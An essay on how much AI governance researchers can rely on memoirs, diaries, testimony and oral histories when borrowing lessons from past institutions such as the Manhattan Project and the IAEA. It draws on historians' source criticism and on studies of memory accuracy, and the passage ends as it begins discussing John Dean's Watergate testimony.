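# How Much to Trust Participant Memoirs When Drawing AI Policy Lessons from History

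## What do AI policy researchers borrow from past agencies, and whose accounts do they rely on?

An insider account is a description of an institution by someone who helped run it. Memoirs are the best-known kind, but diaries, interviews, lectures and sworn testimony also count. Historians of government have long used these accounts and argued about how far to believe them. In the past decade, researchers who want rules and institutions for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have started using them too, as they look for patterns in past agencies that handled a dangerous or urgent technology.

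Most of the precedents come from the atomic age. In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which sets standards for civilian nuclear power and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert material to bombs. In 2024 a US government commission asked for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Others want an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The UK AI Taskforce of July 2026 follows the example of the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic.

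The people who ran these agencies know things that no file contains. They also have reputations and friends to protect, and many of them wrote after they knew how events had turned out. Lessons drawn from an agency's history therefore often come indirectly from people who would like that agency to look good.

### Nuclear lessons for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control", "CERN" and "atoms for peace", then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly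 on the nuclear domain. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, argued only for existing law to cover military AI, or made no recommendation about AI.

The rule about recommendations would exclude an author who studied the early atomic age and decided that it held no advice for AI, so the sample of 43 cannot show how often nuclear history yields a usable lesson.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the years when fission was new and no government had rules for it. Citing the success of Soviet spies, Ord (2022) argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that AI developers cannot put off safety research until just before they reach very powerful systems, because rivals would have the key ideas within two months to two years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that after 1944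 ideas that would normally look naive, such as placing atomic energy under an international authority, won serious support in Washington for a while.

Work on international security borrows from Cold War strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", where each great power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could attack its computing infrastructure. Proposals for treaties and international bodies often cite the IAEA. Their critics cite it too, pointing out that the agency has had trouble with enforcement and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. Studies of domestic safety rules are the newest and most hopeful part of the literature. They cover regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor liability law and accident reporting.

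Critics of this borrowing say that AI is too unlike the bomb. AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and nothing comparable to Hiroshima has settled the argument about its dangers. Hatz reports these objections at length and replies that much of the borrowing does not need the two technologies to be alike. Researchers can use the vocabulary of deterrence theory to describe rivalry, including the ways in which AI rivalry differs, and they can take warnings from failed policies. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it respectable to discuss radical plans now.

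Authors in the sample also acknowledge that history does not show what would have happened otherwise, that the early atomic age is a single case, and that the surviving record has its own biases. Hatz adds that the most relevant period of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can write about it. Early studies looked mostly at the 1940s, while recent ones look at the treaties and inspectorates that came later.

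Nearly all of the review concerns what authors take from nuclear history. It has much less on their sources, which matter most when an author wants a working model to copy.

### An IAEA for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, online July 2025) uses the IAEA as a working model for an International AI Agency. The new agency would have the IAEA's three jobs: writing safety standards for the largest AI models, checking that companies and states follow them, and spreading the benefits of the technology. Belfield takes the pairing of promotion and control directly from Article II of the IAEA's statute. The agency would develop in steps, starting with national AI safety institutes that test new models and pool their results. International summits would turn this shared practice into standards. Remote monitoring would come next, followed by trial inspections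 of data centres. States that stayed outside could not import the most advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

The whole design assumes that the IAEA worked. As evidence, Belfield says that the agency's safeguards at first covered only research and small power reactors but are now "extensive and widely respected", and cites its membership of 178 out of 193 UN states (92%) to support this. To a critic who thinks the agency has already failed, Belfield replies in one sentence that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building consensus, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. That sentence cites one work, a 2023 paper by Maas and Villalobos, which Hatz describes as a literature review of articles proposing new international AI institutions.

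Membership shows that states find the IAEA worth joining, but it is thin evidence that they respect its inspectors, because they may join for technical help with reactors. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme. The cited work reviews proposals for AI agencies. It may well report what other people think of the IAEA, but it is not a study of inspections, and its passage on the agency quotes no inspector, director-general or inspection file.

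Belfield set out to explore a design, says that the debate remains open, and acknowledges that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency began. But the proposal contains very little history of any kind, so it counts against the idea that AI researchers have believed too many memoirs.

### Where the history comes from

The longer histories written for AI policy readers are much better documented. Zaidi and Dafoe study the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of June 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Their reference list has 11 US official documents, 17 other primary sources and more than 100 secondary works, most of them by historians. The only memoirs are President Harry Truman's two volumes. A good share of the primary sources come from participants, including the physicist Niels Bohr's memorandum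 to Roosevelt and an article by Robert Oppenheimer in the *New York Times*, but these were written between 1944 and 1946 to win an argument then in progress. Zaidi and Dafoe single out a historian's book, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, as their most detailed and reliable source.

Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge the limits of relying on historians, who have done less work on the Soviet side and, even on the American side, have covered only what they chose to investigate. The gap on the Soviet side affects a lesson now in circulation. According to Hatz's summary, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and warns that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. That warning depends on the motives of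 Soviet leaders, which are the most poorly documented part of the story, and participants left rival accounts of the plan.

Ord relies even more heavily on historians. Of the report's 126 footnotes, 66 cite two books by Richard Rhodes, whose *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* is the standard popular history. Nine footnotes, which supply most of the cost figures, cite the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project's plants. Two cite the physicist Leo Szilard's writings, and only one cites the memoir of General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project.

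Ord's report seems to rely on insiders more than those numbers suggest, because it quotes them constantly. Ord takes the quotations from Rhodes, so the footnotes name the historian instead of the participant. The quotations include Arthur Compton's recollection of the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Otto Frisch's explanation of why he did not drop the idea of a weapon, Szilard's account of what the politician James Byrnes told him about Congress and the cost of the bomb, and a story about Hitler from his armaments minister, Albert Speer.

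Some arguments depend heavily on these recollections. Ord argues that an invasion of Japan looked like the alternative to the bomb only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, and that this demand began as a slip of the tongue by Roosevelt in January 1943. The evidence for the slip is Roosevelt's own later explanation that the thought had "popped into my mind", though a reader who checked only the footnote would think the evidence came from Rhodes. But the minutes of a White House meeting on 7 January 1943, more than two weeks before he announced the demand, show Roosevelt telling his military chiefs that unconditional surrender would be the only terms.

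Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard began with a doubt about a participant's reputation. Admirers cite Szilard as the man who foresaw nuclear weapons and acted in time to reduce the danger. Grace's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted to know whether this was true. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she used "several primary and secondary sources" and two interviews. As part of the same investigation, Grace interviewed a historian of nuclear secrecy (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*), first asking what Szilard had intended to achieve with his secret 1934 patent on the chain reaction.

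Szilard's reputation survived only in part. His predictions were good, and his campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that project fell behind for other reasons. The letter he and Einstein sent to Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. MIRI reports that it is unclear why Szilard took out the patent, and that he may have wanted either to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention. But in a later account, which Ord quotes, Szilard says he "did not want this patent to become public" because he had read H. G. Wells and knew what a chain reaction would mean.

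AI policy writers seldom cite memoirs, but they still depend on them through historians, who have already chosen which participants to quote. How much this matters depends on the kind of account the historians used.

### How insiders come to write

A diary is both an insider account and a contemporaneous record, meaning one made at the time of the events. The diarist writes on the day or soon after, without knowing what will happen next, and may record motives they would be unlikely to make public. In 1941 Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, told the atomic scientists to keep out of policy, which Roosevelt had reserved for a small committee. Ord notes that Bush's diaries reveal he also wanted to silence two of the physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Diarists are not always this candid, since prominent people often expect someone to read their diaries one day.

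A memoir is an account that an insider writes for publication after the events, knowing how they ended. Truman published his in 1955 and 1956, after leaving the White House, and Groves published *Now It Can Be Told* in 1962, seventeen years after Hiroshima. Memoirists choose which questions to answer as well as how to answer them, so they can leave out decisions they would rather forget.

For an oral history, an archive or a historian records an interview with a participant, often decades after the events. Many projects let the speaker correct the transcript or close it for some years. The Atomic Heritage Foundation has gathered hundreds of such interviews about the Manhattan Project. A well-prepared interviewer can raise subjects that a memoir would leave out, and can record junior staff who would never have found a publisher. The drawbacks are the long delay and the risk that the speaker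 adopts the interviewer's view of what was important.

Witnesses who testify under oath can be prosecuted for lying, but they answer the questions put to them, which may not be the ones that interest a historian. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, Groves testified that from about two weeks after he took charge of the Manhattan Project he had never had "any illusion on my part but that Russia was our enemy". Zaidi and Dafoe quote the remark from two historians' books. An oath discourages false statements about things that someone can check. It does much less to ensure that a general accurately describes what he privately believed twelve years earlier, especially in 1954, when early suspicion of Russia did an officer no harm.

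Agencies also commission accounts of themselves, choosing the author, opening the files and deciding what stays out. Groves ordered such a report from the physicist Henry Smyth, who had worked on the project, and published it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Ord explains that its purpose was to separate what scientists could now discuss from what could still land them in prison. The report therefore covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium, and omitted implosion, the hardest part of the design. The first release included one sentence about a problem called reactor poisoning, which the second release dropped. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the omission that the problem was important. Official histories, like the one behind Ord's cost figures, are produced under a similar arrangement, but professional historians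 write them.

### Four claims in one lesson

Whatever its source, a lesson from a past agency combines four claims: that certain events happened, that the agency's design caused the result, that the result was better than what would have happened otherwise, and that the same design would work for AI. Groves made most of these claims when he wrote that without active and continuing British interest, "there probably would have been no atomic ..." Ord cites this sentence while discussing Britain's part in the project, and adds the last claim by suggesting that similar mergers may help in races towards other technologies.

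| Claim | In the British example |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | British scientists and officials took an active part in the bomb project over several years |
| What caused the result | Their part helped to produce a finished bomb |
| Whether it beat the alternative | An American project on its own would have had no bomb by August 1945 |
| Whether it transfers | Allied programmes in a race for another technology would gain by merging |

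The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Documents can settle most of the first row. In 1941 Britain sent Washington its MAUD report, which set out how a bomb could work. The head of the American committee filed it away, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and British scientists went to Los Alamos in 1943. For the second row, Ord can point to the order of events. After Oliphant's visit the Americans moved to a full commitment, and they spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the three before. But the United States also entered the war in those months, and in September 1942 the project got Groves and top priority for supplies.

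Groves contradicts himself on the third row. Ord points out that he also called British help "helpful but not vital". In both remarks, Groves accepts that the British took part and were useful. The remarks differ only on what would have happened without them, which Groves could observe no better than anyone else. Ord thinks an American bomb during the war would have been very unlikely without Britain. The comparison also depends on which effects of British involvement are counted, because the British team at Los Alamos included Klaus Fuchs, who gave the design of the implosion bomb to the Soviet Union.

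In the last row, nothing Groves saw between 1942 and 1945 bears on whether two AI companies, or two governments, should combine their work. Ord makes that inference himself, and he advises readers to treat the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, not as a map.

The uses of history that Hatz found in the literature depend on the four claims to different degrees. Borrowing the vocabulary of deterrence requires none of them, since the logic would be just as useful if every Cold War memoir were false. Showing that governments can take radical plans seriously requires only the claim about events, that they once did so. A warning based on the failure of the Baruch Plan also requires the cause of the failure and some reason to expect that cause to operate again. The argument for Belfield's agency requires all four claims, and a membership of 178 states supports little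 more than the first.

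## How do historians weigh an account by someone who took part?

Historians weigh a participant's account through source criticism, which means judging a source by who made it, when, for whom and why. They test each statement separately, because an honest author can be right in one and wrong in the next. Groves's remark about British help, for instance, combines a part he witnessed with a part he could only guess at. The classic description of the method is in a French handbook, Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), which warns against the common habit of sorting witnesses into the trustworthy and the suspect and then believing whatever the trustworthy ones wrote.

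Langlois and Seignobos also argue that a sincere tone proves nothing and precise detail proves little, though readers often rely on both. A practised liar can sound more convinced than an honest man who hesitates, and precise detail may only show that the author has a good imagination.

### Time, access and audience

Langlois and Seignobos call the date of writing "the most important point". Scientists write down an observation as they make it, but someone who writes it down years later is recording a memory, which may by then have merged with other memories. They therefore treat every memoir as a second-hand document, even when its author witnessed the events. Psychologists have since measured how much such memories change.

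Richard Ketchum describes an extreme case in American Heritage's *Memory as History*. In 1825, fifty years after the battle of Bunker Hill, some 190 survivors of the revolutionary army gathered for the laying of the monument's cornerstone, and 40 of them said they had been at the battle. The organisers collected their testimony. The historian George Ellis later examined it and found that some of the men could not have been anywhere near the fighting. They had told the story to village audiences for so long that they no longer separated what they had seen from what they had read or heard. The Massachusetts Historical Society sealed the volumes of testimony and kept them as curiosities.

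A historian also asks whether the author was in a position to know. A junior official who recounts ministers' secret discussions plainly was not. Langlois and Seignobos give the less obvious example of a general who describes a battle he commanded. Most of what he knows came from his officers, so most of his account is second-hand too. The head of a large agency is in much the same position. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at sites across the United States, and Groves learned what happened at most of those sites from reports.

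Some things are impossible to observe. Langlois and Seignobos give the examples of a statistical total, the custom of a whole people, and a general judgment on a person or a group. An author can only infer these from smaller observations, so a historian has to ask whether there were enough of them and whether the author reasoned well. A former director's claim that an agency succeeded because it was independent of the civil service is this kind of inference, and having worked there does not make the director much better at drawing it.

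Historians next consider the author's audience and motive. The handbook lists common reasons for bending the truth, including practical advantage, loyalty to a group, vanity and the wish to please readers. It advises historians to ask what the author thought was worth lying for, which may differ from what the historians would lie for themselves. Winston Churchill admitted his motive when he told his assistant Bill Deakin that his history of the Second World War was not history: "This is my case." Roberts recounts this in *Memoiranda*, a survey of British prime ministers' memoirs, and adds that timing affects motive. Harold Wilson published his account of his government in 1971, while he still hoped to return to office, and so could not be objective about it. Edward Heath waited until 1998, nearly a quarter of a century after losing power, by which time he was surer than ever that he had been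 right.

Langlois and Seignobos advise historians to distrust a statement more the better it works as literature, because authors improve their scenes. Ketchum retells a story that calls for this caution, which the physicist Eugene Wigner told about the early history of the atomic bomb. In July 1939, Wigner and Szilard drove out to Long Island to find Einstein. They went to the wrong shore, then circled the right village for about an hour until an eight-year-old boy led them to the house, where Einstein received them in an undershirt with his trousers rolled up.

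Historians can be confident that Szilard and Wigner visited Einstein, because the visit led to a letter to Roosevelt. Whether Einstein was wearing an undershirt doesn't matter. A historian of the bomb would want to use Szilard's statement that Einstein had not heard of a possible chain reaction until that day. That statement needs checking because it credits the two visitors with bringing the news. Wigner's agreement is weak confirmation, since the two men were friends, made the trip in one car, and each had many years to hear the other tell the story.

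### Independent witnesses and private papers

Langlois and Seignobos's handbook puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks that two accounts are independent, so they would count Wigner and Szilard as one witness until someone proved otherwise. A hundred authors who repeat one observation add nothing to it. The best witnesses write separately, belong to different groups and work under different conditions. Close agreement between accounts is a bad sign, since two people who watch the same event never notice the same details in the same order. Two accounts are more convincing when they differ on most things and agree on a few.

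If only one account exists, the historian should attribute it to its author and not present it as established fact. If two accounts contradict each other, the historian should not assume the truth lies between them, because one may be wrong.

Ketchum had to weigh contradictory accounts when he tried to find out how Senator Charles McNary became the Republican candidate for vice-president in 1940. Samuel Pryor, a party official, said the presidential candidate, Wendell Willkie, had telephoned him at five in the morning for advice, and that nobody had ever mentioned Thomas Dewey or Robert Taft for the post. The party chairman, John Hamilton, said Willkie had suggested both men, in a version that reached Ketchum through an uncle. Ketchum then interviewed one of Taft's aides, who remembered taking Taft the offer and bringing back an immediate "No". The aide worked for a rival of Willkie's and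 had no obvious reason to support Hamilton's story, so Pryor was almost certainly wrong about Taft. Ketchum still thinks nobody will ever know exactly how the party settled on McNary.

The strongest check on an insider's account is a paper that its author never meant historians to see. The French medievalist Marc Bloch explained why in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien* (published in English as *The Historian's Craft*), which he wrote during the German occupation of France. He divides evidence into what people left on purpose and what they left by accident. Marshal Joffre, the French commander in the First World War, hoped historians would read his memoirs, but the merchants of medieval Lucca had no such hope for their business letters. Bloch calls people like these merchants witnesses in spite of themselves, and supposes that any historian would trade all the newspapers of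 1938 and 1939 for a few secret diplomatic papers.

He does not think private papers are honest. Ambassadors mislead their ministers and merchants mislead their customers, while memoirists try to mislead the historian. But ambassadors and merchants write for a reader of their own day, and the historian can often work out who that reader was and what the writer wanted.

Even a dishonest memoir contains evidence that its author didn't mean to give. The British historian Arthur Marwick, whose terms appear in *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony*, distinguishes what an author intended to convey from what the author revealed without noticing. Bloch gives the example of the Duke of Saint-Simon, whose stories about the reign of Louis XIV are often invented but show very well how a great nobleman at that court thought. Similarly, Groves's memoir is good evidence of what an army engineer thought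 a well-run project looked like, whether or not the Manhattan Project ran as he describes.

### Admissions

Conor Cruise O'Brien, an Irish diplomat, represented the United Nations in the breakaway Congolese province of Katanga in 1961 and wrote his own account of the events, *To Katanga and Back*. In a passage that *Evaluating Memoirs* reprints from the book, he says that a historian first wants scraps of evidence from the time that nobody wrote for the public or for posterity. Only after exhausting these does the historian turn to memoirs, "reluctantly and skeptically", and then mainly for "declarations against interest". O'Brien suspects memoirists of bad memory, of wanting to win an argument or excuse themselves, and of more than the usual vanity.

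A statement against interest is an admission that harms the reputation of the person who makes it. It is more credible than other statements because people seldom invent things that shame them. George Orwell went further, in a line that *Evaluating Memoirs* also reprints: "Autobiography is only to be trusted when it reveals something disgraceful." But Orwell was writing about the painter Salvador Dalí, and the rule fails for him because he filled his autobiography with disgraceful acts to shock people, which he enjoyed.

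Langlois and Seignobos give the example of Charles IX of France, who claimed to have organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572. Readers took this as a confession, but he had meant it as a boast. Langlois and Seignobos also warn against automatically believing an Athenian who criticises Athenians, since he may be attacking a rival party. They would trust a statement because it counts against its author or his group only where the historian knows what impression the author wanted to make and which group he cared about most.

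Memoirists can also admit mistakes to gain readers' trust. Roberts advises David Cameron that his memoirs will have much more credibility if he owns up to mistakes. Because this is sound advice, readers should expect memoirists to follow it by admitting mistakes that do them little harm. A former official who regrets not having moved faster has admitted almost nothing, and implies that the direction was right. An admission counts for more when it undermines the book's main argument.

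Statements can also be reliable when they embarrass no one. Langlois and Seignobos trust facts that an author mentions in passing and has no reason to alter, facts so large or public that a lie would be pointless, and facts that surprised the author. Agency memoirs contain many facts of the first two kinds, so they can establish who reported to whom, when an office opened and roughly how many people worked there.

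### What Eden left out

None of these tests can detect what an author leaves out. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, sent troops to Egypt in 1956 after President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. That October, British, French and Israeli representatives secretly agreed at Sèvres, outside Paris, that Israel would attack Egypt and that Britain and France would then step in, supposedly to separate the two armies. Eden's account of Suez in *Full Circle* (1960) does not mention this agreement. Roberts thinks the omission fatally weakens the volume and casts doubt on the credibility of the whole enterprise.

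A reader could have checked every sentence of Eden's chapters on Suez, found most of them accurate, and still believed that Britain had reacted to an Israeli attack it had not planned. The motive test helps readers decide where to look for omissions. Eden had told the House of Commons in December 1956 that there was no foreknowledge of the Israeli attack, so he could not describe Sèvres without admitting that he had misled Parliament. When an author has already taken a public position on something, silence about it in the memoir is very weak evidence that nothing happened.

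How far to trust the rest of the book is less clear than Roberts suggests. By the handbook's rule, Eden's silence on Suez is weak evidence about the reliability of his chapters on the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, where he had a diplomatic success to describe and no such secret to keep. But it does show what he was willing to leave out when the stakes were high enough.

Eden also tried to remove the evidence. He sent officials back to Paris to ask the French to destroy every copy of the agreement, and the British copy disappeared. A historian who distrusted memoirs and worked only from British files would have found the same gap as in Eden's memoir. In 1967 another insider, Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister who had resigned over Suez, described the plan in a book. The Israeli copy survived, and its text became public in the 1990s.

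### What only insiders know

The argument for relying on insiders starts with the gaps in written records. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during the Cuban missile crisis, observed that most of the thinking behind decisions never reaches a document. Reynolds (2024), in *What's so Critical About Critical Oral History?*, calls this a central puzzle for historians of foreign policy. Minutes record the option a committee chose and perhaps two it rejected, but not the one nobody raised because everyone knew the minister would hate it. Someone who worked there can also add what an organisation chart leaves out, such as that the deputy made the real decisions or that one adviser could telephone the prime minister at home.

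Officials also deliberately keep things off paper. Reynolds notes that diplomats are careful about what they put in writing, and quotes the Finnish diplomat Pertti Torstila, who wrote that much goes unsaid in ambassadors' official reports because a serving diplomat cannot reveal what he really feels. A minute may record that a department "noted" a proposal, but only someone who was there can explain that the department loathed it and had decided to let it lapse without saying so.

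Written records can also be false, for mundane reasons. Langlois and Seignobos are no less critical of official documents than of memoirs, and say that most were written by people with an interest in deceiving. Rules about form make this worse, because a clerk who has to certify that a meeting followed the proper procedure will do so whether or not it did. They take a signature on a report as evidence that the person agreed with it, but not that he attended the meeting.

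Files also survive by luck. Bloch used to advise anyone writing the history of a French village to find out first who was its lord in 1789. If the lord was a church, the revolutionary state confiscated its papers along with its land, and they are probably still in a public archive. If he was a nobleman who fled, the state seized his papers too. If he stayed in France and kept out of trouble, his family kept the papers, which may since have been lost to rats or house sales. None of this depended on how important the papers were. The files of a temporary agency face similar risks when it closes and its staff go back to their companies.

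In the worst cases the state has falsified the record. Gyáni's *Remembering and oral history* describes an investigation into the death in prison of Géza Losonczy, an associate of Imre Nagy, Hungary's prime minister during the 1956 revolution. The official papers either omitted the circumstances or were demonstrably false. Decades later the historian György Kövér and his colleague Gábor Hanák interviewed prison guards and doctors, and Kövér combined their recollections with the written sources to work out what most likely happened. Guards have their own reasons to be careful about what they say of a prisoner's death, but without their accounts there would have been almost no evidence to work with.

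Gyáni also sees a drawback in preferring early evidence. A diarist leaves out things that do not yet seem important. Years later, when their importance is obvious, the same person may remember them in detail. This is an advantage of memoirs, though it is hard to tell such a memory from one the memoirist has built to fit what came later.

Most of the case for using insiders has the same difficulty. Insiders are most useful where the files are empty, which is also where nobody can check their accounts. The arguments show that a historian of government needs insiders, but they don't make any particular insider more reliable. The fact that only one person could have given an explanation is a poor reason to accept it.

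### Documents on the table

In the 1980s the psychologists James Blight and Janet Lang and the political scientist David Welch tried to address this problem with a method called critical oral history. They brought former decision-makers from all sides of a crisis to a conference lasting several days, along with scholars who had studied the crisis and a large collection of documents, many of them newly declassified. According to UNH Magazine's *Wage Peace, Not War*, there were no scripts or prepared papers. The scholars and documents were there to jog memories and to correct those that were faulty or self-serving. Former enemies also helped correct each other's accounts, since a Soviet general had little reason to let an American official's version go unchallenged.

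The meetings mainly covered the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, they ran from 1987 to 1992 and brought together Kennedy's aides, Soviet participants and eventually Cubans, including Fidel Castro. One of their revelations exposed a gap in *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis.

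In the winter of 1989–90, Bruce Allyn, Blight and Welch used the early meetings to revise the history of the crisis in *International Security*. The next summer the journal published an exchange between them and Mark Kramer, a specialist on the Soviet Union, under the title "Should We Swallow Oral History?" According to Reynolds, Kramer praised the method as innovative but objected that participants misremember and use interviews to shape how others will interpret the past.

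He had good reason to worry about the Soviet witnesses. Several of those who had supplied information by then had not made the decisions they described. They included Khrushchev's son Sergei, the son of the deputy premier Anastas Mikoyan, and one of Khrushchev's speechwriters. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, was much more senior, but Moscow had not told him about the missiles. Much of what these witnesses reported was therefore hearsay under the access test.

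Soviet archives on the Cuban missile crisis were still closed in 1990, so a historian who refused testimony would have had very little evidence about Moscow's decisions. Files also rarely record how a crisis felt to the people involved. According to Reynolds, Blight and Lang used documents to help participants reconstruct how they had felt at the time. American files, for example, could not have settled what the Cubans had feared. At the Moscow meeting in 1989, the Cubans explained that the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961 had convinced them that the United States meant to conquer the island. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, denied that there had been any such plan but conceded that in their place he would have believed the same.

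The 1992 Havana meeting produced the method's greatest success and its clearest failure. Almost in passing, a former Soviet general said that there had been tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba in 1962, ready for use against an American landing. UNH Magazine describes McNamara pulling at his headphones and shouting that the translation must be wrong. American intelligence had not considered the possibility, and American historians had not known to ask about it. Later evidence confirmed that the weapons were there.

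The general, Anatoly Gribkov, also said that Moscow had authorised commanders in Cuba to use the weapons if the Americans landed. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, Gribkov produced a draft order that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had never signed. Gribkov and other Soviet participants then said that Malinovsky had given the authority orally before the commanders left for Cuba. A cable of 27 October categorically forbade them to use the weapons without approval from Moscow. The Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin No. 3 (Fall 1993)* carried a further exchange on the subject, and the commanders' authority remained in dispute.

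Gribkov made both claims at one meeting, but only the claim that the weapons were present has held up. The document he had on the commanders' authority counted against his other claim. An insider might know of a spoken order that the files don't record, so historians can't rule that claim out, but it is too weak to support a lesson about nuclear command.

Reynolds instead criticizes the founders of critical oral history for borrowing the name of oral history without its attention to how people remember. In 2021 he tried a variation on the method, interviewing six retired Finnish decision-makers and one American diplomat about Finland's part in mediating the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh in the mid-1990s. He let them tell the story before showing them documents from the time, some of which they had written.

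Several participants changed their accounts. One document recorded worries that foreigners still thought of Finland as subservient to Moscow, a reputation known as Finlandization. Kari Möttölä, who had treated that reputation as something that ended with the Cold War, now said that Finland's image abroad had been slower to change. Tarja Halonen, then foreign minister and later president, first said that nobody had talked about such things in her day, then said that the fear had been quite hard for Finnish diplomats.

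If Reynolds had shown the documents from the start, he would have heard only the second version. The sample is small and he does not claim it represents officials in general, but it suggests that the order of questioning matters. His interviews also show how a document can replace a memory instead of checking it. Joseph Presel, the American, did not remember a remark that the Finnish papers attributed to him and doubted that he had made it, but added that "if the Finns say I did, I'm sure I did". A historian who counted that as confirmation would be counting the Finnish papers twice. The Finns had also been talking to one another, as Halonen showed when she opened her interview by passing on a colleague's compliment about Reynolds's Finnish.

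### Choosing a historian

Few researchers who write about AI policy will interview a general themselves. They rely on historians, and choosing which historians to read has its own problems. In *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, Lustick (1996) writes that social scientists who use the past to test theories take the facts of a case from historians' books and sort them into the categories their theory requires, but pay almost no attention to how they chose the books.

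Lustick points out that the available histories of most periods disagree about more than facts, because each historian has assumptions about what matters and what counts as an explanation. Social scientists find the histories that share their own assumptions more convincing, so they choose those, and their theory then fits the evidence it helped them choose. For example, someone who believes that strong leaders make agencies succeed will be drawn to a history centred on a strong leader and will find plenty of support in it.

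Lustick wants social scientists to study and explain the disagreements among historians instead of treating one book as the definitive account. He does not conclude that they should go back to the archives themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe, who cite many secondary works, come closer to this than Ord, who relies mostly on Rhodes. Rhodes may well deserve the trust, but a reader of Ord's report cannot see where another historian of the bomb would have chosen different witnesses or given a different reason for the same decision.

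Several histories don't corroborate one another if they all drew on the same participant. If five books take a scene from Groves's memoir, there is still only one witness to it, and the only way to find that out is to follow their footnotes.

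## How accurate are participants' memories when records exist to check them?

Historians usually have to judge an account without a record to check it against, but sometimes there is a tape of the meeting, a log of the calls or a note of what the same person said at the time. Psychologists, anthropologists and management researchers have used such records to measure how often memory goes wrong. Most of their subjects were ordinary people recalling ordinary things, so the error rates do not apply directly to a general's memoir. But the studies show which kinds of statement are wrong most often, and in which direction.

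### Chief executives on their own strategies

The closest match to the head of an agency is the head of a company. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firm's current strategy and, two years later, to recall that earlier strategy. In 58% of cases the later account disagreed with the earlier one, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggested that the executives had either forgotten or wanted to make their past conduct look good.

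Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) re-examined the study in *Retrospective reports in organizational research* and were less pessimistic. They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure used to collect them is reliable and valid. A question is reliable if the same person gives the same answer twice when the facts haven't changed. Strategy is a loose idea, so an executive who thinks "cautious" and "selective" describe the firm equally well may choose a different label each time without having forgotten anything.

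A bad enough question could produce Golden's result with no loss of memory. Suppose the question offers four possible strategies and wrong answers fall evenly on the other three. If the first and later answers were each right about 61% of the time, they would disagree in 58% of cases. But Golden had validated the first set of answers. If those were right 90% of the time, the later ones would have to be right only about 45% of the time to produce the same disagreement, and a badly worded question would not explain why the same people did so much worse the second time.

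Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that Miller and colleagues had left out important aspects of the original research and compared it with studies too different from it. Golden also doubted that the 1992 paper had scared researchers away from retrospective data, since they still used it, perhaps with more precautions. The two sides are close in practice, since Miller and colleagues warn against using retrospective reports indiscriminately and Golden does not ask researchers to give them up.

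In the history of agencies, the finding applies best to statements that sum up an approach, such as "we decided early on to back several designs at once". The executives were recalling their own policy from only two years earlier, whereas Groves published his memoir seventeen or more years after the events. But naming a firm's strategy partly involves interpretation, so the 58% figure is weak evidence about whether a director can remember signing a particular contract.

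### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of an official's memory with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. In June 1972, police arrested five men in the Democratic Party's offices in Washington's Watergate building, where they had gone to tap telephones for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign. White House officials then tried to hide their involvement, and John Dean, Nixon's counsel, had the job of containing the investigation.

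A year later, Dean described the cover-up to a Senate committee in a 245-page statement that covered dozens of meetings. He had no diary, and had gone through his newspaper cuttings asking himself what he had been doing when each story appeared. Some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office.

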